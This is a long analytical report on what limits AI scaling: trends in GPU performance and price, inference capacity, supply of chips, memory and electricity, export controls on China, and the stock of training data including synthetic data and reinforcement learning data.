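Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released up to 2025. They fitted two exponential curves to each measure, one for all the GPUs and one for the best GPU of each year. They used Nvidia's stated peak speeds, which real programs may not reach, and launch prices not adjusted for inflation.

| Measure | Doubling time, all GPUs | Doubling time, best GPU of each year |
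|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 1.43 years | 1.32 years |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.3 to 3.4 years | 2.7 years |
| Launch price | 5.0 years | 3.4 years |
| Power use | 15 years | 8.5 years |

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, grew about 30% a year for the best GPUs, while their 16-bit performance grew 69%. Programs that constantly fetch data from memory therefore benefit less and less from faster calculation, a problem engineers call the memory wall.

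Higher prices offset part of the gain in performance. Across all GPUs, 16-bit performance grew about 62% a year and price about 15%, so performance per dollar grew about 41% a year, doubling every two years. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year since 2023 is slightly higher. Performance per watt grew about 55% a year.

These trends include the one-off gains. Growth of 69% a year multiplies performance about 12,000-fold over 18 years, compared with 512-fold for doubling every two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit hardware and Tensor Cores raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. Without that jump, the best GPUs would have improved by about 48% a year, and their performance per dollar by about 21% instead of 37%. The lower figures are a better guide to future progress if nobody finds another improvement of that size.

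Other estimates of this progress differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, compares the 16-bit performance of older chips with the 4-bit performance of newer ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Some earlier studies put growth in 16-bit performance 26 to 37 percentage points a year below theirs, partly because those studies gave heavy weight to chips that few people use.

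### Better chips and more chips

Training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020. Longer training runs account for a factor of 1.4, and better chips account for another factor of 1.69 if developers always used the best GPU of the year. The remaining factor of about 2.1, or 5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.69), must come from using more chips.

The best GPUs have also become 23% more expensive each year, so buyers get only part of the improvement without paying more. The table separates that part from the part they pay extra for, and gives each source's share of total growth, measured in doublings.

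| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 2.1x | Nearly half |
| Longer training runs | 1.4x | A fifth |
| More expensive chips | 1.23x | An eighth |
| More performance per dollar | 1.37x | A fifth |

Improvements in the chips themselves therefore account for about a fifth of the growth. This split is approximate, because the chip trend starts in 2007 and the training trend in 2020, and any switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training would appear in the table as extra chips. But known chip counts support the split, rising roughly 2.5x a year from Megatron-Turing in 2021 to Grok 3 in early 2025.

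Three other comparisons give similar proportions:

- The performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5x a year while their hardware cost doubled, according to Epoch AI, so each dollar bought 1.25x as much.
- OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its compute grew around 4x a year, so each watt supported about a third more compute.
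- Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in its third quarter of 2026 than in its second, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports. Their combined computing power doubled, which makes the average chip about 21% more powerful.

In each case, expansion accounts for 70–80% of the growth and better hardware for the rest.

### Why FLOP can mislead

All these figures measure how fast a chip can calculate, but inference is often limited by how fast the chip can read from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and stores each in 8 bits, which takes 70 gigabytes. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read every weight from memory. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most 48 tokens per second. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, two per weight. At that rate the chip does less than 7 trillion operations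 per second, under 1% of its peak, so raising the peak tenfold without faster memory would not produce tokens any faster.

Companies get around this by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. This is harder with AI agents, because an agent builds up a long history of earlier steps, and the chip has to store data about that history and read it again for every new token. Each agent has its own history, so the chip can't share those reads among agents.

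Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index in November 2026. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* added memory and communication between chips to the usual comparison of speeds. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on the index's agent workloads, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6x, while its 8-bit compute had grown 2.6x. Capacity for agents doubled about every five and a half months, and compute about every nine. Counting chips in H100-equivalents, which depend on peak speed, badly understates how many more agents companies can now run.

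The compute available for training did not necessarily grow 4.6x as well. Training processes huge batches of data, so the chip uses each weight many times after reading it, and FLOP remain a reasonable measure. Part of the gain in capacity for agents is probably temporary, because it comes from replacing groups of eight GPUs with groups of 72. It will fade once most chips in use are in large groups.

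The index also depends on how fast each user expects an answer. Nexithon Technologies describes two tests of Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, and the result of either could be reported as the system's performance. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced nearly 49,000 tokens per second, but only 32 for each user, and one user in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens per second and usually waited less than 0.2 seconds for the first one, but the system produced only about 800 tokens per second in total.

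Some gains in inference do not require new chips. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran real coding sessions on a group of eight B300 GPUs. When they added shared flash storage for the agents' histories, output per GPU-hour rose 3.7-fold, because the GPUs no longer had to recalculate data they had already produced. WEKA sells such storage and has an interest in the result, but the test shows how much capacity operators can lose by using their existing chips inefficiently.

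### The next generations

Nvidia (2026) published benchmark results in November for Vera Rubin, its successor to Blackwell. Vera Rubin is designed to reach 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. That must be the speed of a single GPU, since a rack of 72 B300s already does about 1,000 quadrillion. One B300 does 14 quadrillion, so the new GPU would be about 3.6 times as fast in that format.

Nvidia claims much larger gains in energy efficiency. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that Vera Rubin does up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as GB300. Nvidia also says that in a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, GB300 ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H100's generation. Multiplied together, these figures suggest a gain of up to 600-fold in about four years, compared with about sixfold at the long-run rate of 55% a year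 for performance per watt.

Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of test. Artificial Analysis counts how many agents a system can serve while answering each one at a minimum speed. An older system that can barely reach that speed serves very few agents, so the ratio between old and new is enormous. With a lower minimum speed, the ratio would be much smaller. The gain is real for users who need fast agents, but it is not a general rate of hardware progress.

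Later plans rely heavily on adding more silicon. In March 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra for 2027 and a generation called Feynman for 2028. Rubin Ultra was to be twice as fast as Rubin at 4-bit arithmetic by combining four large pieces of silicon instead of two, so each piece would be no faster than before. AMD announced a rack of 72 linked GPUs for 2026, the same number as in Nvidia's rack.

Slower hardware progress would matter most if budgets levelled off, because developers could no longer make up for it by spending more. Performance per dollar would grow about 7-fold in five years at 49% annual growth, but only 2.6-fold at the 21% that remains without the one-off gains. The outlook is even worse for work limited by memory, because memory bandwidth per dollar among the best GPUs has grown only 5.6% a year, which compounds to about 31% over five years.

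The clearest sign that the gains were running out would be a new generation of chips with little more 16-bit performance per dollar than the last, even if its 4-bit performance had risen a lot. That could happen because performance stalled or because prices rose as fast as performance. Rated power has already climbed from 700 watts for the H100 to 1,100 for the B300, released three years later. That is growth of 16% a year, about twice the long-run rate for the best GPUs, so a growing part of each new chip's speed comes from using more electricity.

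## Whether enough chips and electricity can be supplied

Most of the growth in compute has come from using more chips rather than better ones. For that to continue, manufacturers must make many more chips every year, and data centre operators must find the electricity to run them. In late 2026 memory is in shortest supply, but electricity may become the main limit later in the decade.

### How many chips manufacturers sell

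The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Forecasters more often quote its older figure of 3.3x a year for total capacity, but Epoch AI fitted that figure to quarterly sales too, as Emberson explained in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. The two rates therefore differ mainly because the older one starts in 2022 and includes the surge of 2023. Over four years, sales would grow 119-fold at 3.3x a year and 39-fold at 2.5x, so using the older rate makes a forecast for 2030 about three times as high.

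Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates most of them from revenue and prices. Most error ranges in its *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The estimates for Nvidia are the most reliable and those for Amazon the least.

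The slowdown since 2023 is too large for these errors to explain. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 77,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 450,000 a year later, 5.8 times as many. From the third quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2024, its sales grew only 2.4x. The error ranges for the H100, which made up most of those sales from 2023 on, are under 20% either way. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% range of 2.7x to 4.1x for the older trend, which is entirely above 2.5x. Only the further slowing since 2024 is statistically uncertain, and sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which the data did not yet include, could reverse it.

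These figures count all chips delivered, including those not yet installed. If installation takes three months and the stock grows 2.5x to 3.3x a year, between a fifth and a quarter of the computing power delivered so far is not yet running.

### The largest sites

In Epoch AI's data, the record for the largest data centre rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site in August 2024 to about 1.1 million at Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee, in July 2026. Epoch AI projects no new record until October 2027, when another Google site would reach 2 million. If the record kept to its trend of doubling every seven months, it would be nearly 4 million by then.

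That gap may shrink, because Epoch AI lists planned sites only after construction has started, and builders can turn empty land into a working data centre in under two years. If the gap remains, developers will find it harder to train on one site. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, if the trend held, the largest training run two years later would use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projects that no single site could hold such a run until November 2027, and then only if the developer used most of the site for it.

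The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which it runs for Anthropic, first. The site's computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November, while San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The doubling times for computing power and electrical power imply that computing power per megawatt rises 43% a year, close to Epoch AI's finding that AI hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year.

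### Fabrication, packaging and memory

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory prints many copies of a circuit. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced wafers. A packaging plant then mounts the silicon that does the calculating, called the logic, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a base with thousands of fine wires. TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS. Fabrication happens about 16 weeks before a chip ships, and packaging about eight weeks before. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro then build the chips into servers, a step that depends much less on any one supplier.

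In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. AI companies can therefore get more wafers by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but they can get much more HBM and packaging only if manufacturers expand production.

TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. The company's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still called capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026 (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Wafers were also in short supply by then. In June, Wei said that demand had "outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

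TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on its third-quarter earnings call. But a factory it recently added to its plans will not start mass production until the first half of 2028. TSMC's capital expenditure for 2026 is $60–64 billion, less than a tenth of what the four hyperscalers plan to spend.

The memory shortage will probably last longer. Memory in the best GPUs has grown more slowly than their performance, so each unit of computing power comes with about 24% less memory every year. If sales of computing power grow 2.5x a year, HBM output has to grow about 1.9x. The HBM market grew that much in 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion, though higher prices may account for part of the rise.

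SK Hynix, the world's second-largest memory maker and a supplier to Nvidia, has warned that the memory shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). It expects 2027 to be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Long-term agreements cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028, though Schoon (2026) reports in *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030* that the company is sold out through 2029.

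Buyers are paying high prices for this memory. SK Hynix's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 80% of its revenue. Memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares*. Ganglani reports that the shortage has also cut into the profit margins of companies that make phones, PCs and game consoles, and made price increases harder to avoid.

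Lack of money does not explain the shortage. SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, less than half of its operating profit for the third quarter alone. Memory makers have reason to be careful, since a factory they plan during a shortage may open during a glut, a risk Howell (2026) raises in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by about half from their mid-year peak, as investors worried that AI spending would slow.

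### Electricity for one run and for all of them

The largest training runs draw more than 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI, working with the research institute EPRI, found that this figure has grown 2.2x a year. The growth in power depends on three other rates:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length)

If compute grows 4.5x a year and both efficiency and run length grow 1.4x, power grows 2.3x. Epoch AI expects run length to grow only 10–20% a year from now on, so power would grow about 2.8x a year. It forecasts that the largest runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW). If runs stay at about two months, as recent reports suggest, power would have to grow 3.2x a year, or compute would grow more slowly.

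Single training runs are only part of the demand for electricity, because AI's use is split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts total AI data centre capacity at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026. If each draws 1,100 watts, like a B300, and servers, cooling and other overheads double that, these chips will need about another 13 GW.

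The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects much slower growth. Under governments' stated policies, it expects the world's data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. That is about 375 terawatt-hours a year, or an average of 43 GW. If AI sites use two thirds of their capacity on average, operators would add about 64 GW over five years. That is about 13 GW a year, and Nvidia's 2026 chips alone would need all of it.

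The IEA's projection conflicts with the trend in chip sales. If the computing power sold grows 2.5x a year and chips' energy efficiency grows 1.4x, the electricity needed by each year's new chips grows 1.8x a year. Under the IEA's projection, that amount could barely grow. Either a shortage of electricity will slow chip sales well before 2030, or data centres will use far more electricity than the IEA projects.

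The IEA attributes supply constraints to delays in connecting data centres to the grid and to shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can now supply, and developers will not build all of them.

Developers can avoid waiting for the grid by generating power on site. The largest data centres proposed in the first half of 2026 would run entirely off the grid, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). On-site power usually costs more, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. An H100 and its share of the data centre draw about 1.4 kilowatts. Paying an extra 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for four years would add about $2,500 to the cost of a chip that sells for around $25,000. This supports Epoch AI's view that power is less of a bottleneck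 than most people think. But off-grid sites need generating equipment, which may be hard to get quickly.

Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Each site processes part of the data, and the sites exchange adjustments to the model's weights. Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would need about 830 megawatts, less than the two largest sites already have. Spreading out a run reduces the load on any one grid but not the total demand for power. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

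### The argument over a compute crunch

Some people fear a "compute crunch", in which demand for inference grows faster than the supply of chips and leaves too little compute for training. The table shows how this could happen if supply grows 2.5x a year and the compute needed for inference grows 4x. It starts with inference, training and experiments each using one unit.

| | Total supply | Inference | Left for training and experiments |
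|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| After one year | 7.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| After two years | 18.75 | 16 | 2.75 |

In the second year, the compute left for training and experiments would shrink even though total supply was still growing quickly.

But newer chips do more inference for the same amount of compute. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in the last year, so inference would take a larger share of compute only if demand for agents grew faster than that.

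Demand may have grown faster than that in early 2026. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 3.5x in eight months, equivalent to 6.5x a year, and chip rental prices also rose. Spending on coding agents among OpenAI's researchers has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI, though it cannot keep growing at that rate for long.

Revenue growth then slowed sharply, perhaps because demand weakened or because the companies had no spare compute to sell. Anthropic was still paying extra for short-term compute in the third quarter, which suggests that it, at least, did not have enough. Developers facing a shortage could raise prices or limit usage instead of training less. They would keep less compute for training if they put current revenue ahead of the next model.

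### Export controls and China's own chips

In China the main constraint is the supply of chips, partly because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips and of the machines that make them. Nvidia designed weaker chips to comply with the rules, but the government later banned those too. According to Epoch AI, the A800 and H800 were legal to sell there until October 2023, and the H20 from about February 2024 to April 2025. The H20 cost about half as much as an H100 but had only 15% of its computing speed. While sales of these chips to China were legal, they made up about 15% of Nvidia's total.

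The American government has since allowed conditional exports of the more powerful H200. Exporters must show that these sales will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. This is hard to show during a memory shortage, since each H200 contains 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wants to keep the export controls. It estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. They would equal over three times the expected 2026 output of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. But exports could also take customers from Huawei. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers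 will keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia. Huawei's share is so small largely because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Most of its 2026 chips use foreign HBM or a slower substitute.

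| Huawei chips in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 430,000 | HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 | Other smuggled HBM |

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China supplied in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects the weakness of the chips themselves to matter more by then. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it fits only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area.

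Chinese chips also need more electricity for the same work. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. But China makes so few AI chips that the extra electricity they need hardly limits it yet. If each chip uses 700 watts, doubled to cover overheads, all of Huawei's 2026 chips would need about 2 GW, less than Microsoft's largest planned site in Wisconsin.

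### What would show that supply sets the pace

If supply limits growth, prices stay high and late deliveries make companies spend less than planned, whereas if money is the limit, buyers cancel orders and prices fall. By this test, supply limited growth for most of 2026. Memory makers earned exceptional profits, the cost of renting chips rose, and Microsoft cut its spending plan in October because other companies had delivered capacity late.

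If chip sales slow, it will be hard to tell whether the cause is a shortage of electricity or of money. A company stops ordering chips if it lacks either the electricity to run them or the money to buy them, and memory prices fall in both cases. Counting the data centres in operation would help, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its database covers only 44% of the world's AI compute. The rent for chips that are already running is a better guide, since it would stay high if electricity were short and fall if AI companies ran out of money.

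## Whether training data keep growing

More chips and electricity help with training only if a developer also has enough data. When Allen and Chan named large datasets as a driver of progress in 2017, the standard example was a collection of hand-labelled pictures. *Will We Have Enough Data?* reports that for much of the 2010s, the largest image datasets were based on ImageNet, which had about a million pictures. Language models learn by predicting the next token of ordinary text, which needs no labels, so developers could collect trillions of words from the web. Developers of reasoning models added another kind of data, problems with answers that a computer can check.

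The human work needed to obtain each item of training data has fallen and then risen again. Labelling a picture takes seconds. Web text took developers almost no work, because people had already written it for other reasons, but an expert can take hours to write a hard mathematics problem with a reliable answer. Forecasts of when data will run out mostly cover web text.

### When public text runs out

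Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues made the best-known forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (2022). They estimated that the world had 4.6 to 17 trillion words of high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and filtered web pages, and that this stock grew 4–5% a year. The largest training set already had about 2 trillion words, and training sets were growing by more than 50% a year. They expected developers to use up the high-quality text before 2026, lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060.

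Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* summarizes a 2024 revision of the forecast and gives two reasons for it. Carefully filtered web pages had turned out to train models better than curated collections, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. Models could also train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised the effective stock another two to five times. The new estimate was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A single training run would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

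Bengio and colleagues still put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, close to the 2022 estimate. But Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so the revised figure is a better guide.

If training sets grow by a constant factor, the time left is

years = ln(stock ÷ current training set) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

The table starts from Llama 3 in April 2024. Epoch AI found that training sets had grown 2.7x a year. The slower rate of 2x a year applies if compute grows 4x a year and developers split it in the usual way between larger models and more data. The best amount of data then grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles each year.

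| Usable public text | Used up at 2.7x a year | Used up at 2x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | Early 2026 | Start of 2027 |
| 300 trillion tokens | Spring 2027 | Summer 2028 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |

On the faster trend, the largest training set would now have about 200 trillion tokens. Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, puts the training sets of leading models at tens of trillions of tokens, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training set size for several of their largest systems. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the stock of training data the best models have used.

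Developers can also change how much text they need. They may train a small model on extra text because it is cheaper to run than a large one. Using five times as many tokens per weight raises the data needed for a given amount of compute by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would bring the date when text runs out forward by a year. A developer short of text can instead train a larger model on the same data. Epoch AI estimates that this could bring gains equivalent to using 100 times more compute before they level off, though the resulting models would cost more to run.

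The training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would need about 820 trillion tokens at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per weight. That is nearly three times the central estimate for public text, which already assumes that training repeats the text several times. Developers will probably need more than public text to stay on trend until 2030.

### Pictures, private messages and better selection

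The internet has around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI counts each image or second of video as 22 tokens, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. Public audio adds 50 to 100 trillion. With 300 trillion tokens of text, the total is roughly 800 trillion, almost exactly what the 2030 run would need.

This total depends heavily on the assumption of 22 tokens per image. Some models encode an image as 1,024 tokens, which would multiply the count by 47 without adding any information. Such differences could explain why Bengio and colleagues put video alone at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ tokens. They point out that a video frame carries less meaning than a paragraph of text. Researchers also know little about whether pictures improve a model's writing or reasoning, so video is a more reliable source of data for models that have to interpret video than for models that write or reason.

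Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social networks and messaging apps each contain about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) tokens. Because training sets grow so quickly, adding this private text to the public web would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Using it would also seriously violate users' privacy, and rival companies own different parts of the data.

Some developers get more from less text by choosing it carefully, which can save a lot of data and compute. Stanford HAI's report gives the example of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, whose developers removed duplicates and selected text by quality. The report calls the model's results comparable to those of Grok 4 on several benchmarks, although Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many weights. But a gap remained on a 2025 mathematics contest for high-school students, where Olmo 3 scored about 78% and Grok 4 about 93%, so Olmo failed about three times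 as often.

### Training on text that AI wrote

AI models can produce as much text as developers will pay for. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were already generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence in 2026 that such synthetic data could make up for a shortage of real data in the first stage of training. Mixtures of real and synthetic text sometimes sped up training five- to tenfold, but the finished models were no better than those trained on real text. The evidence for synthetic data was stronger in the later stages, when developers refine a model.

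One common way to produce synthetic text is to have a model rewrite existing documents, for example as paraphrases or textbook chapters. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) concludes from earlier work that synthetic text has to stay grounded in its source. Grounding reduces the risk of invented facts, but it also means rewriting mostly repeats what people have already written.

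To get better text than a model normally writes, developers can let it compute for longer. Suppose a new model has N weights and needs D tokens, so that training takes 6ND FLOP. The model that writes the data was trained with a tenth of the compute, so it has N ÷ √10 weights, and it needs 2 FLOP per weight for each token. If it spends ten times the usual compute on step-by-step reasoning, the cost of writing the data is

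2 × (N ÷ √10) × 10 × D ≈ 6.3ND

Generating the data would thus take about as much compute as training on it. Epoch AI made this estimate in 2024 and called it very speculative, because nobody had shown that the method worked for the first stage of training a frontier model. If it does work, a developer that had to generate all its data would need about twice the compute. Training compute doubles about every five months, so that developer would fall only about five months behind the trend.

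### Whether models degrade on their own output

*The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026) argues that models trained on the output of earlier models may become less diverse and repeat their predecessors' errors. Developers who collect web pages for training may include such output unintentionally. Stanford HAI cites an estimate by Graphite that AI has written more than half of newly published online content since January 2025.

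The best-known evidence is an experiment by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), which *From AGI to ASI* cites. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this for several generations. The output steadily worsened and eventually became nonsense. When they kept 10% of the original articles in each round, the decline was much smaller.

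When models train on text written by earlier models, rare facts can disappear by chance. Suppose one document in a million mentions a fact, and each model writes a million documents that mention it, on average, as often as its own training data did. The first model has a 37% chance of never mentioning the fact, in which case later models trained only on their predecessor's documents can't learn it. The chance that the fact survives is only 27% after five generations and 16% after ten. Common facts last much longer, so the text becomes more uniform before it becomes obviously wrong.

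Keeping the original documents prevents this loss, because every new model can learn the fact again. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that errors kept growing when they replaced the earlier data with each generation's output, but levelled off when they added the output to the earlier data. Stanford HAI also reports that real data in the training set can prevent a collapse, but that adding more synthetic data does not necessarily improve the model.

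Developers have good reason to follow the safer approach, since they still have their older web collections and can filter what they add. Filtering helps only to the extent that they can judge the quality of the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, covers the risks of synthetic data and strategies for curating and evaluating it. The experiments are therefore a reason to collect data carefully, but they do not show that synthetic data must fail.

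### How a few problems become billions of tokens

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how reinforcement learning works in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. DeepSeek started with a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and had it answer each question 16 times. A program checked the final answer to each mathematics problem, or ran the code against a set of tests. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the other 15:

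advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If four of the 16 answers are correct and only correctness counts, the correct ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, without anyone having to write out a solution. On a 2024 mathematics contest, this training raised the share of correct answers from 15.6% to 77.9%.

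DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 32 questions each, going through its collection of questions 1.6 times. That implies about 208,000 different questions and 5.3 million answers. Given the limits on answer length, those answers contained at most 200 billion tokens. If the average answer was 4,000 tokens, as Epoch AI inferred from DeepSeek's charts, the total would be about 21 billion.

Published estimates of generated tokens are often much higher than DeepSeek's figures suggest. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) calculated 2 trillion tokens by assuming 65,536 answers per step, based on DeepSeek's earlier work. DeepSeek later disclosed that it used 512. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* says that tens of millions of human tokens led to "trillions" of generated ones. That is roughly a hundred thousand generated tokens for each human one, whereas DeepSeek's figures suggest about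 a thousand.

Even so, the method got a large improvement from very little human data. The generated text came to about 0.1% of the text used to train the original model. Reinforcement learning makes web text more valuable but cannot replace it, because the model needs that earlier training to get some answers right. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them.

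The same is true if all 16 answers are right, so a set of problems loses its value as the model improves. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), DeepSeek's recipe goes through the problems repeatedly until the model stops improving. After that, a developer needs harder problems. One researcher told Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) that the recipe might have inspired almost all work that year on reinforcement learning in language models.

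### The market for problems and text

Epoch AI expects hard problems with easily checked answers to become especially valuable, above all in work customers pay for, such as software engineering. Besides the problems themselves, developers need a way to check the answers. For part of its training data, DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming contest sites, which had not published their tests. It had an AI model write candidate tests, used correct human solutions to discard faulty tests, and kept those that caught incorrect solutions. This process was largely automatic, but it depended on thousands of people having already tried the problems.

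Developers can afford to pay experts for such work. If each problem cost $500, a new set as large as DeepSeek's would cost about $100 million, or 1% of what Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter. Paying people to write ordinary text on the scale of the web is far less practical. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing all day could write 70 trillion words in a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

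Developers also pay for text that already exists. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* described deals for Reddit posts and news articles in 2024. In May 2025, the New York Times agreed to license its content to Amazon. Stanford HAI connects such deals to a decline in openly available training data. Websites can put their text behind a login, block the programs that collect it, or post a request not to collect it.

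American courts have so far given great weight to how developers obtained their copies. In June 2025, the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* ruled that training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion for about 500,000 books, or $3,000 each. Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but warned that training could often be illegal if AI output harmed the market for the original works.

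Paying for books at the settlement's rate would cost far more than buying copies. If a book has 100,000 tokens, the settlement came to 3 cents per token, so 10 trillion tokens would cost $300 billion. Buying those 100 million books for $20 each would cost $2 billion. The settlement paid for past piracy and did not set a licence fee, but it shows how expensive data could become if courts required developers to pay every author. In 2024, Epoch AI thought copyright was unlikely to reduce the total amount of data much, though it could limit access to books and news.

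### Where data still run short

Data are most likely to limit progress in fields with few records and no quick way to check an answer. AlphaFold could learn to predict protein shapes only because biologists had spent decades collecting measured structures. Epoch AI expects similar models for other molecules to need similar databases. Battlefield recordings and classified reports are also scarce, and most developers cannot use them.

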